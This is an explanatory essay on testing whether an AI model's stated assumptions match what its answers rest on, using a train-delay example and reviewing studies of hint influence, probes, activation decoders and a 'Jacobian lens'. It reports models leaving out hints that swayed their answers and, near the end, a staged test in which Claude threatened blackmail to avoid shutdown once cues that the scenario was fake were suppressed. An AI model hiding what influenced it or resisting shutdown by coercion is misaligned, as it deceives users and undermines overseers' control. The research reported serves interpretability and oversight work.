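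ArgGYM includes a task that tests translation. A model receives a description in controlled English and has to write the corresponding rules. Deveci and colleagues run the model's rules and the correct ones, and check that the same conclusions hold in both, rather than comparing the rules word for word. They can do this because they generated each description from rules they already had. The traveller has no correct rules to compare against, but can run a smaller test by adding "the 7:40 is 20 minutes late" to the program. If the answer is still yes, the translation has left something out.

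## Is the stated assumption the one the answer rests on?

The traveller can also run the late-train test on a model by adding "the 7:40 is 20 minutes late" to the question and asking again. A list of assumptions needs this kind of check because it can include assumptions that don't affect the answer and omit the one that does.

Suppose the model replies, "Yes, assuming you get a seat." A stated assumption is one that the reply includes, in this case getting a seat. But a traveller who stands all the way arrives just as early. An operative assumption is one that the answer depends on, whether or not it is stated. Here, it is that the train is at most ten minutes late. The traveller could reserve a seat and still reach the door at 10:05 because the train was 15 minutes late. A study that only counts how often models disclose assumptions would score this reply as a success.

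### Changing an assumption and asking again

The basic test is to change one assumption, ask again with everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes. The table shows this test for the train example, in which the train is due at 9:35 and the walk to a ten o'clock meeting takes 15 minutes.

| Added to the question | Correct answer | What the opposite answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
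| "I'll have to stand." | Yes | The answer depends on something irrelevant |
| "The train will be five minutes late." | Yes | The model treats any delay as too long |
| "The train will be 20 minutes late." | No | The answer doesn't depend on the delay |
| "A strike has cancelled the 7:40." | No | The answer doesn't depend on whether the train runs |

If the model's answer includes "assuming the train is at most ten minutes late" but is still yes for a 20-minute delay, the answer does not depend on that assumption. The delay tested must be longer than ten minutes, because a traveller who tries only five gets a yes and may wrongly conclude that delays don't matter.

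Asking once is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and even a new date in the prompt can change its answer to an arithmetic problem. Suppose the model says yes in 18 of 20 runs of the original question, 17 of 20 when the traveller has to stand, and 2 of 20 when the train is 20 minutes late. The drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance, but the drop from 18 to 2 almost certainly isn't.

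The test misses any assumption that nobody thinks to vary, such as the absence of a strike. It also misses assumptions that matter only together. For example, a delay and a walk that are each acceptable can still add up to more than 25 minutes. A backup such as a taxi can also hide an assumption, because the answer changes only if the walk is too long and there is no taxi. For ten yes-or-no assumptions, there are ten single tests, 45 tests of pairs, and 1,024 combinations in all.

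Mentioning a delay also makes the model take it into account. If the model answers no for a 20-minute delay, the traveller learns that the yes depends on the train being reasonably punctual, but not whether the model took delays into account when it first said yes.

### Influences that models don't mention

Researchers can measure how often models leave out something that affected an answer by planting an influence and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

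One kind of hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five added text and influenced the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
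| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint about their own earlier answer. If this carries over to ordinary conversations, a model that has already told the traveller yes may say yes again without mentioning that its earlier answer influenced this one.

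Anthropic had found lower rates in 2025, which Young gives as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with his own 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. He suggests his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. The scoring method matters, because a second method put his overall rate at 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. The rates are therefore rough, but even at 82.6%, about one influenced answer in six has no acknowledgment.

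A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a count of keywords such as "professor", the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

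Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. Its absence leaves the user uninformed whatever the cause, but "suppress" may be too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room for an explanation.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because the hint can act by changing the steps. In one example, the reasoning reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that nothing may block. In another, it skips options the model had considered without the hint. A reader who checks such steps can find the mistake without knowing what caused it. Similarly, if the traveller mentions that a colleague trusts the 7:40, and the model then writes "the 7:40 is reliable", the traveller can check that claim against the operator's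 record. But the traveller may mistake the model's claim for independent confirmation of what the colleague said.

Researchers can also look for where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) keeps the reasoning up to a certain sentence, has the model write the rest many times, and records how often it reaches each answer. Repeating this from different sentences can show whether one step changed the outcome or a small bias built up gradually.

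### Assumptions that models can state but don't use

A model can also infer a correct assumption but not use it in its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with conversations that contain clues to the user's country, such as a mention of shopping at the French website Fnac.com or a phone number in the French format. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows, and the model has to reply with a number and a unit. The expected unit is °C for a French user and °F for an American. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model to name the user's country.

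With one clue, the best model from each family correctly named the user's country about 80% of the time, and almost always with two. Its choice of units for temperature, distance, speed, size and price improved much more slowly as clues were added. A model could therefore list "You live in France" as an assumption and still give a price in dollars.

The models' defaults also did not all match a single country. With no clues, the models that guessed a country chose the United States most often, and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly used metric units for measurements, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

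Ordinary step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap. Telling models to work out the user's background before answering narrowed it further, and the best models then chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country. Smaller models still chose the right unit less often than they had named the right country. This supports asking for assumptions before the answer instead of after it, though the evidence covers only assumptions about where the user lives.

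Miao and colleagues tested mostly open models, plus one small, fast commercial model. Human annotators playing the chatbot's part weren't perfect either, choosing the expected unit a little over 85% of the time in the main conversations. Asking for the country may have prompted an inference that the model didn't make when answering the question about the picture.

### Predicting the model's other answers

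If a list of assumptions describes how a model behaves, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

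If a model answers "Yes, if the train is no more than ten minutes late", it should say yes when told the delay is eight minutes and no when told it is 12. If it says yes to both, the condition doesn't describe its behaviour. "Yes, barring disruption" doesn't let us predict either answer, because it's unclear how long a delay counts as disruption.

The researchers measure two properties of an explanation. Precision is how often the predictions that the explanation supports are right. Generality is the variety of questions it applies to, calculated as one minus the questions' average similarity. An explanation about one train on one Friday may be precise, but the reader can learn little from it about other journeys.

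One study tested explanations of news summaries and medical advice. For the summaries, GPT-4 Turbo explained what it would include and then summarised other articles. Student annotators checked whether the elements named in the explanation appeared in the new articles and summaries. Precision was 0.81 when the explanation came before the summary and 0.89 when it came after. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59, and generality was also lower.

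The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the researchers' examples, someone with chest pain during exercise is advised to exercise less intensely. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may advise stopping the supplement instead. New information should override a default in this way, but the missing exercise suggestion still lowers precision. The annotators also found that GPT-4 Turbo had broken down only 57% of the medical explanations correctly. They checked for items that the researchers assumed a reader would expect, rather than predicting answers themselves.

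When the researchers gave the model its original explanation along with the new question, precision rose to 1.00. A service could likewise give the model its list of assumptions with each later question, so that later answers follow the list. The list would then be a good guide to those answers, but that would not show that it was accurate about the first one.

### Reading assumptions from the activations

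Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for an assumption there instead of asking the model to state it. A common tool is a probe, a small program that uses the activations to estimate, for example, whether the model treats a sentence as true.

One way to build a probe is to average the activations for many true sentences, average those for many false ones, and subtract. The difference is a direction *v*. For a new sentence with activations *h*, the probe calculates

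*p* = σ(*v* · (*h* − *m*))

where *m* is the average over all the sentences and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the averages are (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones, then *v* is (2, 0) and *m* is (2, 1). A sentence with activations (2.5, 4) gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe leans towards "true".

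A probe can respond to things that should make no difference. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on Llama 2 and OLMo, both now old. The study placed a relevant statement, such as "Four children are playing in some water", before "The children are wet", then replaced it with an unrelated statement or random characters. When probes had been trained on sentences with no statement before them, the replacements often changed the reading about as much as the relevant statement did. In Llama 2 7B, training with relevant statements reduced the replacements' effect to between about 40% and 80% of the relevant statement's effect. A probe for "the train is on time" could therefore give a different reading because of an unrelated remark.

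A probe can also detect a pattern that has no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations for one statement towards "false", and the probe's reading for a second statement that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the direction they shifted along plays some part in the model's inference, but they measured the effect with the probe, not with the model's written answers.

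In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot assumes about them, such as their gender, and lets them change it. With such a tool, a user can run the change-and-ask-again test in one click, by changing an assumption and seeing whether the answer changes. The display is only as reliable as its measurements. Jonathan Zittrain, faculty director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, expressed a similar reservation in *The Atlantic*, writing that people could try to make a model "believe" something different. The display also covers only the attributes its designers chose, so a display of assumptions about the user would not show an assumption about a late train.

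In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second model, called a decoder, to answer free-form questions about the original model's activations, so the questions were not limited to a fixed list. To make training examples, they put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before an ordinary question, recorded the activations, and paired them with questions and answers about how the original model would behave. They often hid the instruction's activations from the decoder, so that it had to learn from the instruction's effect on the activations for the rest of the text.

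In one example, a hidden instruction told a model to act as the mathematician Claude Shannon, and its reply mentioned a codebreaker. That reply would also have fit Alan Turing, but the decoder described Shannon's work on information theory, using only the activations from the user's message. The decoder was 10.8 percentage points more accurate at uncovering hidden instructions than GPT-4, which was given the user's message and the model's reply but not the activations.

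If the traveller asks a decoder, "Does the model assume that the train is on time?", the answer is another stated assumption that needs testing. A decoder is itself a language model, and it might output "yes" because that is a plausible assumption about any train.

### Swapping one concept for another

More recent work combines reading the activations with changing them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives a score to each token in the model's vocabulary:

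lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*))

Here *h* is the activations at one layer. The matrix *J* estimates how a small change in *h* affects the final layer at the same point in the text and at later points, averaged over a thousand prompts. Norm rescales the final layer's numbers, *W* converts them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations generally make the model more likely to write.

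Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research, describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the lens. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This change shows that the model was using the concept to produce its answer, which the lens reading alone could not show.

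A model can rely on an assumption for one task but not for another. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the language it had named didn't predict the language it would write in.

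The paper's measurements suggest why this can happen. The researchers split each concept's activation pattern into the part captured by the lens and the rest. The lens part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variation in the pattern. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. A model's reports about a concept therefore depend mainly on a small part of the pattern, and other processing can use the rest.

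Asking about an assumption can also change what the lens shows. In one test, Claude supplied a suitable adjective as the next word of a passage, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers instead asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear while Claude read the same passage. A request for assumptions may likewise bring up concepts that the lens did not show when Claude produced its answer.

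The lens has revealed at least one unstated assumption that affected behaviour. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on assuming the scenario was not real, though suppressing several patterns at once may have had other effects.

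For the traveller's question, the lens might show "delay" or "strike", but its basic form works with single tokens, so it can't show "at most ten minutes late". Anthropic describes the lens as an imperfect method that only approximates what the model has available.

Some assumptions may not be in the activations. A model can add 15 minutes to 9:35 and answer yes without representing anything about delays, even though the answer depends on the train being roughly on time. Changing the delay and asking again would reveal that assumption even if reading the activations did not.

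### Could a list make people trust an answer too much?

A list of assumptions can make an answer look carefully checked. If this makes readers trust the answer more, a bad list could do more harm than no list. The traveller who reserved a seat had met the only condition the model mentioned, and might well have felt more confident of arriving on time.

Learning that the train will be at most ten minutes late makes an on-time arrival more likely, but learning that there is a free seat does not. A reader who gains equal confidence from either check is trusting the list of assumptions too much.

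None of the studies described here measured this effect. Limpijankit and colleagues cite earlier work in which successful explanations helped people use AI systems and anticipate their mistakes, but their own six student annotators checked explanations against outputs and did not decide whether to rely on an answer. To test the objection, researchers could show people the same answers with a list of operative assumptions, a list of irrelevant ones, or no list, and count how often they accept wrong answers. The objection would be right about irrelevant lists if they made people accept more wrong answers than no list did.

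A service could reduce the risk by testing each assumption before showing it. Testing five assumptions would take 60 runs, with ten for the original question and ten for each change. The service could then remove the assumption about the seat from the list, because it makes no difference to the answer. It would have to keep assumptions that matter only in combination, such as those about a moderate delay and a longer walk. It would still miss a strike that nobody had thought to include.
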